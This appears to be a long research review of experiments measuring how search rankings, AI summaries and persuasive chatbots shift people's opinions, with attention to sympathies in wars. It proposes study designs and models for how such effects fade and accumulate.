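The most obvious objection to the American experiments is that participants barely knew the candidates. Those in the online version rated their familiarity with them at 1.9 out of 10, so many presumably started with no opinion to change. The Indian voters rated their familiarity with their candidates between 7.7 and 8.5, and the shift among them was about a fifth as large.

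Familiarity is probably part of the reason, since within the American sample the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The two experiments also differed in other ways. The Indian one had three candidates, and Epstein and Robertson admitted that they chose its pages with a limited understanding of Indian politics.

The American participants also got nearly all their information about the election from the mock search engine. Indian voters were in the middle of a real campaign, so the 3.6-point shift is a better guide to the effect a biased ranking might have during a war that is constantly in the news.

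Neither experiment shows whether its effect lasted. Participants searched and voted in one sitting, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might be temporary. They speculated that repeated searches would strengthen it, which *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* later examined.

### What replications found

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the experiment with three topics: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. All participants said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively, on the same measure as before. In the AI experiment, the number of people choosing that view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, or 12.6 points. On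 an 11-point scale, the shift was roughly a third of a standard deviation.

This replication came from Epstein's own institute. Independent teams have had mixed results. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, list several earlier experiments in which people adopted the view that a search page favoured, on subjects including medical treatment and vaccination. But they point out that in all of these experiments the favoured view came first and also made up most of the first page of results, so people might have been responding to the balance of what they read rather than its order.

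Draws and colleagues separated the two explanations. They recruited people with mild views on five topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and gave them ten search results split equally between the two sides. Some participants saw a strongly biased order and others a less biased one. Most people changed their attitudes after searching, but the order did not affect how their attitudes changed. An exploratory analysis suggested that people had moved towards the majority view among the pages they examined. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) extended the test to several searches in a row, and again the level of bias had no effect on attitude change.

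These results are compatible with Epstein and Robertson's. Their participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, where five of the six results favoured the same candidate even in the disguised version. The order mattered there because it determined what people read. If a search page about a war has both sides' accounts near the top, which one comes first may make little difference.

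### A single answer above the list

Before AI summaries, Google and other search engines began placing a "featured snippet", a short passage copied from one website that appears to answer the user's question, at the top of some results pages. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2023), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, tested snippets on health questions with 96 participants. Participants found the information in snippets more credible than that in other results, whether or not it was accurate, and an incorrect snippet could leave them with a false belief.

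Many questions about a war have no right answer, unlike health questions, which often do. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) used three topics on which reasonable people disagree: school uniforms, intellectual property and whether obesity is a disease. The 182 participants had no strong opinion on the topic they received. Each saw a search page with a featured snippet that argued for or against a claim, followed by nine ordinary results that alternated between the two sides.

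Participants tended to move towards the snippet's position even though the rest of the page was balanced. They also adopted its type of reasoning. After reading a snippet that defended school uniforms on practical grounds, people were more likely to give a practical reason themselves. Someone who picks up a way of reasoning about a war, such as judging each strike by its legality, may apply it to later reports.

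Draws and colleagues had also used balanced pages and found no effect from the top position alone. Unlike a top result, a snippet or an AI summary can be read without clicking and looks like the answer to the user's question.

### AI summaries of health debates

Xu, Dash and colleagues tested such summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

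Four-fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, wrote the summaries from the headlines and short descriptions on the page. The researchers told it to stress only the benefits in half of the summaries and only the harms in the rest. The remaining 396 participants, the control group, saw no summary.

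| Outcome | Shift towards a benefit summary | Shift towards a harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 SD (could be chance) | 0.21 SD |
| Views on policy | 0.04 SD (could be chance) | 0.23 SD |

Attitudes moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both directions. Policy views moved clearly only when the summary stressed harms. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two effects on policy views were equal, so it is too early to conclude that warnings are more persuasive.

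Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a modest effect. Harm summaries shifted attitudes by a further 0.17 SD at the top. The gain for benefit summaries was smaller and could have been due to chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

The control group's page contained all the information in the summaries, and the two groups spent about the same time on the page. Xu and colleagues therefore changed opinions just by selecting some of the available facts and repeating them in a box. The airstrike summary that omits the residents' account could do the same, even if the reader has the full report on the same screen.

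People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade on several outcomes. Benefit summaries also had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic, though harm summaries did not show this pattern for attitudes. Xu and colleagues measured familiarity after participants had seen the page, so the page may have affected the familiarity ratings.

If sympathies in a war have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a shift of 0.25 SD would be about six points. This is probably too high for a typical AI summary of a war, because the researchers deliberately slanted their summaries, whereas an ordinary summary of a disputed question would usually give some space to both sides. If real summaries were a quarter as one-sided and the effect fell in proportion, the shift would be about 1.5 points. The topic could also matter, since many people feel a religious, ethnic or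 political connection to one side of a war, while few think of artificial sweeteners as part of their identity.

The study also differed from a real search because participants had not chosen the question and could not click on the links, and most finished in under five minutes. Real users might skip the summary, check it against a source, or read it more carefully because they want to know the answer.

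### AI-written history

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* by including summaries with no deliberate slant. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to establish ethnic studies departments.

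Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one. For the default version, the researchers asked for a summary and told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the slanted versions, they first gave it a set of survey answers typical of a liberal or a conservative. All the summaries were factually accurate, so they differed in framing and emphasis.

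Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). People who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47. The default AI summaries raised the average by 0.14 SD, to 3.57, and the liberal ones raised it by 0.28 SD, to 3.67. The conservative summaries lowered it by 0.13 SD, to 3.36. The default summaries, which came from a neutral request, therefore shifted opinions half as much as summaries that were deliberately liberal.

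The default result is more relevant to AI intermediaries and wars than that of any other experiment described so far, because most people who ask about a war don't request a slanted answer. Wikipedia is also a realistic example of what people might read instead of an AI summary. But the result is fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further test moderately supported there being no effect at all. The overall difference was statistically significant, so there may well be a small effect, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure.

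The deliberately slanted summaries produced clearer differences between groups. Liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. If summaries about a war had the same effects, the first pattern would shift the national average and the second would push people further apart.

Bias may not be the whole explanation for the default result. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which appears to draw on the same experiment, found that people who read the AI summaries also answered more factual questions correctly than those who read Wikipedia. The difference was 0.48 SD, much larger than the effect on opinions. The researchers had trimmed the Wikipedia articles to the same length, but the AI versions had shorter sentences and were easier to read. Some readers may have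 changed their opinions because they absorbed more of the facts. Something similar could happen with a war if a chatbot explained the death toll more clearly than a newspaper did.

The experiment can't show whether AI summaries have less influence on opinions about famous events, because participants read only about two obscure ones. The researchers chose these because they expected people to have fewer settled views about them. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, quotes Karell's guess that summaries of the September 11 attacks would "probably" have had no effect. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

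### How a summary differs from a ranking

A search engine that ranks a Ukrainian news site first still shows the site's name, and the reader can open a Russian site further down the results. An AI summary combines several reports into one account. It may link to them, but a reader who doesn't follow the links can't tell which government supplied a casualty figure or what another report said about the same strike.

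A slanted summary should influence people more than a slanted ranking. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks that Epstein and Robertson cite, the first result received a third of the clicks and the second received 18%. People who saw the same ranking therefore read different pages, some of which may have contradicted each other, whereas a summary gives everyone the same text. Earlier research cited by Bink and colleagues also found that people engage less with the other results when a direct answer appears at the top. If Draws and colleagues are right that the balance of what people read matters more than its order, summaries are important because they have a large influence on that balance.

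However, a summary is much shorter than the material behind it. In the American online experiment on rankings, people spent an average of five minutes with the mock search engine and could read whole articles. An article about a bombed apartment block may include photographs and an interview with a survivor, which a 100-word summary reduces to a casualty count. A summary can also give both governments' positions in two sentences, whereas the top-ranked article may give only one government's position.

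Hiding the source could lead readers to accept claims from a state outlet they distrust, but it could also make them doubt facts they would have believed from a familiar newspaper. The experiments don't show which reaction is more common. Xu and colleagues used invented web addresses to keep the reputation of real sites from affecting the results, so their control group couldn't recognise the sources either.

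For these reasons, the effects of biased rankings are a poor estimate of the effects of AI summaries. The ranking experiments are more useful for identifying who is likely to change their mind and why.

### Distant wars and heavily covered ones

An AI summary of a war should most influence readers who know little about it, have no firm sympathies and won't hear much about it elsewhere. All three are more likely with a distant civil war that rarely makes the news. The AI may also have fewer independent reports to draw on, so one government's statements could make up more of the answer.

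People have usually seen footage, headlines and arguments on social media about a heavily covered war before they ask an AI about it, so much of the summary will repeat what they already know. Many will also have taken a side, as 77% of Americans had in Gallup's February 2026 poll about the Israelis and the Palestinians. Epstein and Li, Draws and colleagues, and Bink and colleagues all restricted their experiments to people without strong opinions, so their results may not apply to many of these people.

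Still, people who have taken a side can change their minds, as the swing in the year before that poll suggests. A summary might sway those with only a slight preference.

AI summaries of a heavily covered war may shift national opinion more than summaries of a war few people read about, even if they move each reader less. If 2% of a country reads summaries about a distant war and each reader moves six points on the sympathy scale, the national average moves by 0.12 points. If 40% read summaries about a heavily covered war and each moves by one point, the average moves by 0.4 points. The second group will probably also see many more summaries over a year, which matters if the effects accumulate.

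### Testing summaries against their sources

None of the experiments above compared real AI summaries of a current war with the articles behind them. Researchers could do this with tools they already have. Each morning for a month, they could enter common questions about the war into a search engine and save the AI summaries and every article they cite. The same day, they would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups.

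| Group | What participants see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI summary alone | The effect of a summary that replaces other reading |
| 2 | The articles it cites | The counterfactual source |
| 3 | A search page with links and the AI summary | Ordinary use |
| 4 | The same search page without the summary | The effect of adding a summary to a search |
| 5 | A summary by a journalist, based on the same articles and of the same length | Separating the AI's choices from the effect of brevity |

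Participants would rate their sympathies from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and answer separate questions about facts and policy. The difference between groups 1 and 2 comes closest to the target quantity because it shows how sympathies differ when a summary replaces the original reports. Researchers should keep the articles at their original length for this comparison. Trimming them, as Karell and colleagues did with Wikipedia, makes it easier to isolate the effect of wording but removes one of the main differences between an article and a summary.

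Experiments should also let people stop reading or choose which links to open. Some participants assigned to the articles will read only a headline, as they would at home. An intention-to-treat comparison would include these participants, so it would measure the effect of providing a summary to people who might not have finished the article.

The experiment would need many different summaries. Shu and colleagues used two events and Xu and colleagues used four topics, so a few unusual texts could have strongly influenced their results. If each participant saw one of 60 summaries at random, researchers could estimate both the average effect and how much it varies between summaries. An average near zero could mean either that summaries have no influence or that their effects cancel out.

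Auditors could score the slant of every summary and article without knowing the experimental results. If a summary that is 20 points more favourable to Ukraine than its sources moves readers further than one that is 10 points more favourable, larger studies could reasonably use the scores to measure exposure. If the scores don't predict how far readers' views shift, researchers would learn little about changes in sympathy from a weekly audit.

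The main obstacle is the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires 392 people per group, close to the 400 that Xu and colleagues recruited. An effect of 0.14 SD, the size they found for the default history summaries, requires 800. An effect of 0.05 SD, just over one point on the 100-point scale, requires almost 6,300. Asking about sympathies beforehand reduces this number, because researchers can then account for most of the difference between individuals. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the number falls to about 2,260 per group.

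Running the experiment on two wars, one heavily covered and one that participants barely know, would double the cost. But it would test Karell's guess about famous events and show whether estimates from obscure topics are useful for the wars most people ask about.

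## Experiments with chatbot conversations

Unlike an AI summary, a chatbot can ask what someone thinks and answer their objections. Researchers have measured the effect of such conversations on more than 100,000 people. They usually instructed the chatbot to change the person's mind, and most of the conversations were about domestic politics, so the results don't apply directly to someone who asks an ordinary assistant about a war.

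### Six minutes on the war in Ukraine

One experiment, reported in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), did deal with a foreign war. In December 2024, Walter asked American adults how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who chose it, so all 811 participants started out favoring either more or less support. They then had six minutes to chat with GPT-4o.

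Walter instructed one version of the chatbot to bring people to the midpoint from either direction. Its arguments included Russian atrocities in Bucha and the value of American exports to Europe for people who wanted less support, and the risk of nuclear escalation and the US national debt for people who wanted more. A comparison version discussed the same subject without trying to change anyone's opinion.

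| Change after the conversation | Persuading chatbot | Comparison chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the midpoint | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Moved away from the midpoint | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Kept the same opinion | 62.1% | 83.7% |
| Switched sides at the same distance | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On average, the persuading chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the comparison chatbot did, an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. Walter describes this as a fall in polarisation of about 20 percentage points but doesn't explain the calculation.

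Walter questioned the participants again an average of 29 days later. The second survey used a different researcher name and page design so that it looked unrelated, which made it harder for them to guess which answer the researcher wanted. Of the original sample, 70.1% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Those who returned had shown almost the same effect in December as the full sample, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

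The chatbot changed opinions about a war, but it moved liberals and conservatives in opposite directions. Among people who talked to it, the average score fell from 4.70 to 4.53 for liberals and rose from 2.84 to 2.95 for conservatives. In a country with equal numbers of each, the national average would have fallen by only 0.03 points. A chatbot that argued for one side throughout might have moved people just as far in a single direction, but Walter didn't test that.

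The experiment also measured a policy preference, not sympathy. Even when arguing for less aid, the chatbot described the invasion as "a severe violation against a peaceful nation", so someone could accept its argument and still feel just as much sympathy for the Ukrainians.

Walter calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. If it had pushed people further from the midpoint, the difference between the groups would overstate the persuading chatbot's effect. It doesn't seem to have done so. The gap between liberals and conservatives in the comparison group barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.84 points, and slightly more people moved towards the midpoint than away from it.

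A chatbot that presented both sides might itself have moved people towards the middle, though, which would have narrowed the difference between its effect and the persuading chatbot's. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter gave some participants a list of arguments for both sides. They moved 0.24 points towards the midpoint, compared with 0.14 for people who talked to a persuading chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of this movement may have happened without any arguments, because people who start away from the middle tend to answer closer to it when asked the same question again.

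*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared balanced and reinforcing chatbots directly. Of the people who talked to the balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion afterward, compared with 33% for the reinforcing chatbot and 59% for a chatbot that always disagreed. This suggests that Walter's choice of comparison made little difference, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

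### Larger experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them about 9 points towards the position it argued for, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them 6.1 points. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

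The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

Many of those facts were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a chatbot trying to produce many supporting facts runs out of true ones.

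Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with chatbots that argued for one of the candidates. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans took part and that the chatbots had a stronger effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

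AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. Familiarity with the candidates may partly explain the difference, as in the search-ranking experiments.

Newer models appear to be more persuasive than political advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The advertisement failed to play in that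 part of the experiment, so the researchers estimated its effect by adjusting a result from their earlier work.

Chen, Kalla and Le also found that telling a chatbot to concentrate on information didn't always make it more persuasive. In their second experiment, the instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Across 4,790 conversations, the use of named sources and numbers had no clear association with how much people changed their views.

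This disagreement matters for questions about wars because ordinary answers to them consist largely of factual claims. If factual claims are the main reason people are persuaded, an assistant could change people's sympathies even if no one instructed it to. If persuasion depends more on how forcefully a chatbot argues, an ordinary answer should have a much weaker effect.

### Persuading, slanting and answering

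Suppose someone asks a chatbot why ceasefire talks have failed. If its developer has told it to persuade, the chatbot blames one government and keeps arguing when the user objects. If the developer has given it a slant, the chatbot answers the question but opens with one government's security concerns and leaves the other side's casualties until the end. An ordinary assistant has no instructions about the war, so any slant in its answer comes from its general training or the pages it retrieves.

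All the main experiments described so far tested chatbots that were instructed to persuade. They are most relevant to the possibility that a government or company might give a popular chatbot such instructions. They don't show how much people's views change when they ask an ordinary assistant a neutral question.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to test the effect of slant alone. Their 336 American participants rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 to 8, then discussed it with one of three chatbots, which were meant to frame the same facts differently. One presented cuts as a way to fund schools and healthcare, another presented military strength as the basis of a stable economy, and a neutral one asked balanced questions.

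| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| For lower spending | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| For higher spending | +0.18 |

Only the chatbot that favoured higher spending had a significantly different effect from the neutral one. But the results don't isolate the effect of the frame, because Wise and colleagues also told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user. They recruited 514 people but excluded 178 who lost their connection, sent fewer than six messages or didn't finish the survey. If people who disliked their chatbot's arguments were more likely to quit, those who stayed would have been easier to persuade.

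Wise and colleagues also reported a backfire effect, in which some people moved away from the chatbot's position. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored lower spending, 12 ended up wanting more spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A preliminary test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* provides stronger evidence on slant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable account of it or a balanced one. The favourable account moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and an effect of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. The initial effect was less than half the 0.36 SD that the same researchers found for a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot, though that conversation was about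 a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The comparison with a balanced chatbot shows what the slant added, but the researchers had adapted the instructions from their covert persuasion experiment, so even this test didn't completely separate slant from persuasion.

No published experiment appears to have measured how an ordinary assistant's answers to neutral questions affect people's sympathies in a war, though several studies come close. In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, more than a thousand people used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, but only as a baseline for comparison with a persuading version. Measuring the unmodified assistant's own effect on people's views would have required another group with no assistant.

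The same limitation applies to the result for the neutral chatbot in the defence experiment. Preferred spending fell by 0.25 points in that group, but the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so it is unclear whether the chatbot caused the drop.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) is closer to international affairs. Its first study had 554 British participants and included a neutral chat and a page of static information as comparisons. A role-play conversation raised support for refugees more than either the chat or the page did. None of the conversations changed perceptions of refugees significantly more than the neutral chat did. Comparing the neutral chat with the page would come closer to measuring the effect of AI intermediaries, because it would show what a chatbot adds when it isn't trying to change anyone's mind.

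The best available estimate is the 0.14 SD shift that Shu and colleagues found for default AI summaries of American history. It comes from text rather than conversation, and it may not replicate.

### The argument from low exposure

Some political scientists expect AI to change public opinion very little, however persuasive it is in experiments. Their argument starts from John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. In a survey experiment, the researcher ensures that participants receive the message by paying them all to have the conversation.

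Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people $1 to talk to one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations moved opinion by five percentage points, the average change across everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points.

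They estimated that persuading one voter cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the survey, and that advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest estimate from 12 experts. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The sceptical case is therefore stronger than the published costs suggest, at least for campaigns that have to recruit their audience.

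The next premise is that most people seek little political news. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect this to stay true even when AI is widely used. They think AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, since the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best may be the ones people are least willing to have without being paid.

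This premise is plausible for most wars most of the time, but interest rises sharply when a war breaks out, and people with relatives in the region may follow it every day for years. Average exposure could therefore be low even if exposure is heavy in some weeks or communities.

Sceptics can add that competing messages offset one another, roughly as they do in election campaigns, where each party advertises against the other. Someone who gets a pro-Ukrainian answer from a chatbot may hear the opposite from a relative or a podcast. The premise is weaker for AI intermediaries, because different chatbots don't necessarily take different sides. Chupilkin's audit found that the models' scores leaned towards Ukraine in every language, so a user who switched between models might get similar arguments from each.

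Opposing messages are also scarcer where a government controls the press. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan and colleagues warn that governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into it. A chatbot built this way would repeat the local news instead of offsetting it.

If all three premises hold, large effects in experiments are compatible with almost no change in a population's sympathies.

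Chen and colleagues measured how many people would click on an advertisement to discuss politics with an unfamiliar chatbot. AI intermediaries don't have to recruit an audience this way, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a war has already started the conversation and wants an answer. That person may also ask follow-up questions, and reaching them costs almost nothing.

People may also trust an assistant more than a chatbot they know is trying to persuade them. Lin and colleagues' participants knew this about their chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or a human.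 Suspicion of bias seems to affect persuasion more than knowing that the answer comes from a machine.

The eight-week experiment tested the sceptics' argument under more natural conditions. Velez and colleagues first gave people a month to get used to the assistant, during which their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then instructed the assistant to argue subtly against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Although they tried to create openings, 40% of these users never encountered the subject. The average shift was 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

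Low exposure explains only part of that gap. If the people who never encountered the subject didn't change their views, the other 60% shifted by an average of about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.06 SD, which is still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A chatbot that mentions an argument in passing is probably much less persuasive than one that debates it, even among people who encounter the argument.

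Neither side can use these results to settle the question for wars, because the experiment didn't require participants to be curious about a universal basic income. A better test would let people choose a news topic, then randomly assign those who chose a war to read about it through an unmodified assistant or the source they would normally use. Researchers could also assign people who chose other topics to read about the war in one of these two ways. If the assistant changed sympathies only among people who hadn't wanted to read about the war, ordinary use would have little effect. If it changed sympathies among people who had, the effect of ordinary use would depend on how many such people there are and how often they ask.

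Users in the study by Velez and colleagues raised the war in Iran less often than jobs and the economy, which supports the sceptics, at least for American voters in general. Iranian Americans may have asked about the war far more.

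## Whether effects last and add up: experiments with repeated exposure

Someone with family in Tehran or Kharkiv may ask a chatbot about the war several times a week for a year. The total effect on their sympathies depends on how long each answer's effect lasts and whether later answers add to it.

### A model of steady exposure

Suppose a person sees about the same amount of AI-written news about a war every week. Each week they keep a share r of the previous week's effect and receive a new push, b. Both are measured against the source they would otherwise have used:

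This week's effect = r × last week's effect + b

The effect grows until the amount that fades each week equals the new push. From then on it stays at:

Long-run effect = b ÷ (1 − r)

The table uses an invented push of 0.02 SD a week.

| Share kept each week (r) | Effect after 8 weeks | Effect after a year | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| 80% | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
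| 90% | 0.11 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 97% | 0.14 SD | 0.53 SD | 0.67 SD |

An effect of 0.02 SD is too small for almost any experiment to detect. Repeated weekly, it adds up to only 0.04 SD if half of the effect survives each week, but to 0.20 SD if nine tenths survives, which is not far below what Xu and colleagues found for deliberately slanted health summaries. The long-run effect therefore depends on r, the share that survives each week, which researchers seldom measure. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, found that nearly all experiments tested opinions right after exposure and that later follow-ups were rare.

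The model also implies that surveys could miss the effect, because sympathies stop moving once it reaches its limit. A pollster who questioned the same chatbot users in the tenth and twelfth months would find no change and might conclude that the chatbot had no influence, even if it had shifted their sympathies by 0.20 SD.

### How quickly one conversation's effect fades

Of the outcomes that studies have measured again some time after an AI conversation, warmth towards a group is probably the closest to sympathy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The political chat made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had gone a week later. About 0.15 SD remained, mainly among the more extreme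 partisans.

Effects on policy opinions seem to last longer. Walter's chatbot still had a detectable effect on views about aid to Ukraine after 29 days. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a favourable account of social media, and about 60% of its effect remained after three weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British political opinions remained after a month.

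The evidence on refugees is weaker. The role-play conversation initially raised British participants' support by 9.7 percentage points. In a separate experiment with a two-week follow-up, the effects were smaller and could have been due to chance. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* suggests that lasting change may require repeated conversations, but doesn't test this.

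Two small studies of moral judgment also followed people for about two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that favoured judging actions by moral rules and others to one that favoured judging them by their consequences. The first chatbot's effect shrank over two weeks but didn't disappear, while the second's showed no significant decline. The paper suggests that persistence may depend on the moral principle, but each group had only about 60 people, and finding a significant decline in only one of them doesn't show that the effects faded at different rates. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up just 47 people and acknowledges that its results can't show whether such effects would persist, strengthen or fade over months or years.

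*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on British policy questions. The chatbots initially moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained, about a seventh of the initial effect.

That is more than one would expect from the one-month result. Keeping 36% to 42% of an effect after a month is equivalent to losing about a fifth of what remains each week. At that rate, less than 1% would be left after five months. The experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of an effect fades quickly while the rest lasts a long time. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found a similar pattern for newspaper opinion pieces, whose effect fell by about half in ten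 days and then stayed at that level for up to a month.

This matters a great deal for the long-run effect. The next table compares fading at a single rate with an invented two-part pattern that roughly matches both follow-ups.

| Pattern of fading | Remaining after a month | Remaining after 7½ months | Effect of 0.02 SD a week for 8 weeks | Effect of 0.02 SD a week for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
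| People keep 80% of the whole effect each week | 38% | Under 1% | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD |
| People keep 50% of one part (60% of the push) and 97% of the other (40%) | 38% | 15% | 0.08 SD | 0.24 SD |

Researchers couldn't distinguish these patterns with an eight-week experiment, even with a follow-up after one month. But after a year of steady exposure, one pattern produces more than twice the effect of the other. To estimate the long-run effect, researchers need follow-ups at six months or later, even if only a small part of the original effect remains by then.

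People may also retain what they learn for longer than the feelings that came with it. Dowling, Henderson and Miller called their experiment on learning and opinion change "Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift". For example, someone could remember a death toll from a chatbot long after the sympathy it evoked has faded.

### News articles a week apart

The most thorough attempt to measure whether effects last and add up used partisan news instead of AI. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with American adults.

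The first experiment began in November 2017 and was about legalising marijuana. It had 7,393 participants in the first week, 4,926 in the second and 4,526 in the third. In each of the first two weeks, participants read an article supporting legalisation from the liberal channel MSNBC, an article opposing it from the conservative channel Fox News, or one about grocery shopping. Some participants, selected at random, could choose their article, and the rest had to read an assigned one. In the third week, participants only answered questions.

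To measure persistence, Baum and colleagues looked at people who read an assigned article in the first week and chose their own in the second. The Fox article moved opinions by 0.14 SD in a conservative direction, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The effect was about the same a week later and 0.22 SD in the third week, but the margins of error overlap heavily, so the apparent growth could easily be due to chance. The MSNBC article had no clear effect in any week.

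In the other two experiments, in July 2021, participants were asked which of nine technology companies the government should break up. One experiment used pairs of articles and the other video clips, and this time nobody received anything in the second week. The table shows how each source changed the average number of companies people wanted to break up, compared with food-related content.

| Source | Right after | A week later |
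|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox articles | −0.21 | Near zero |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Fox video | −0.31 | −0.11 (could be chance) |

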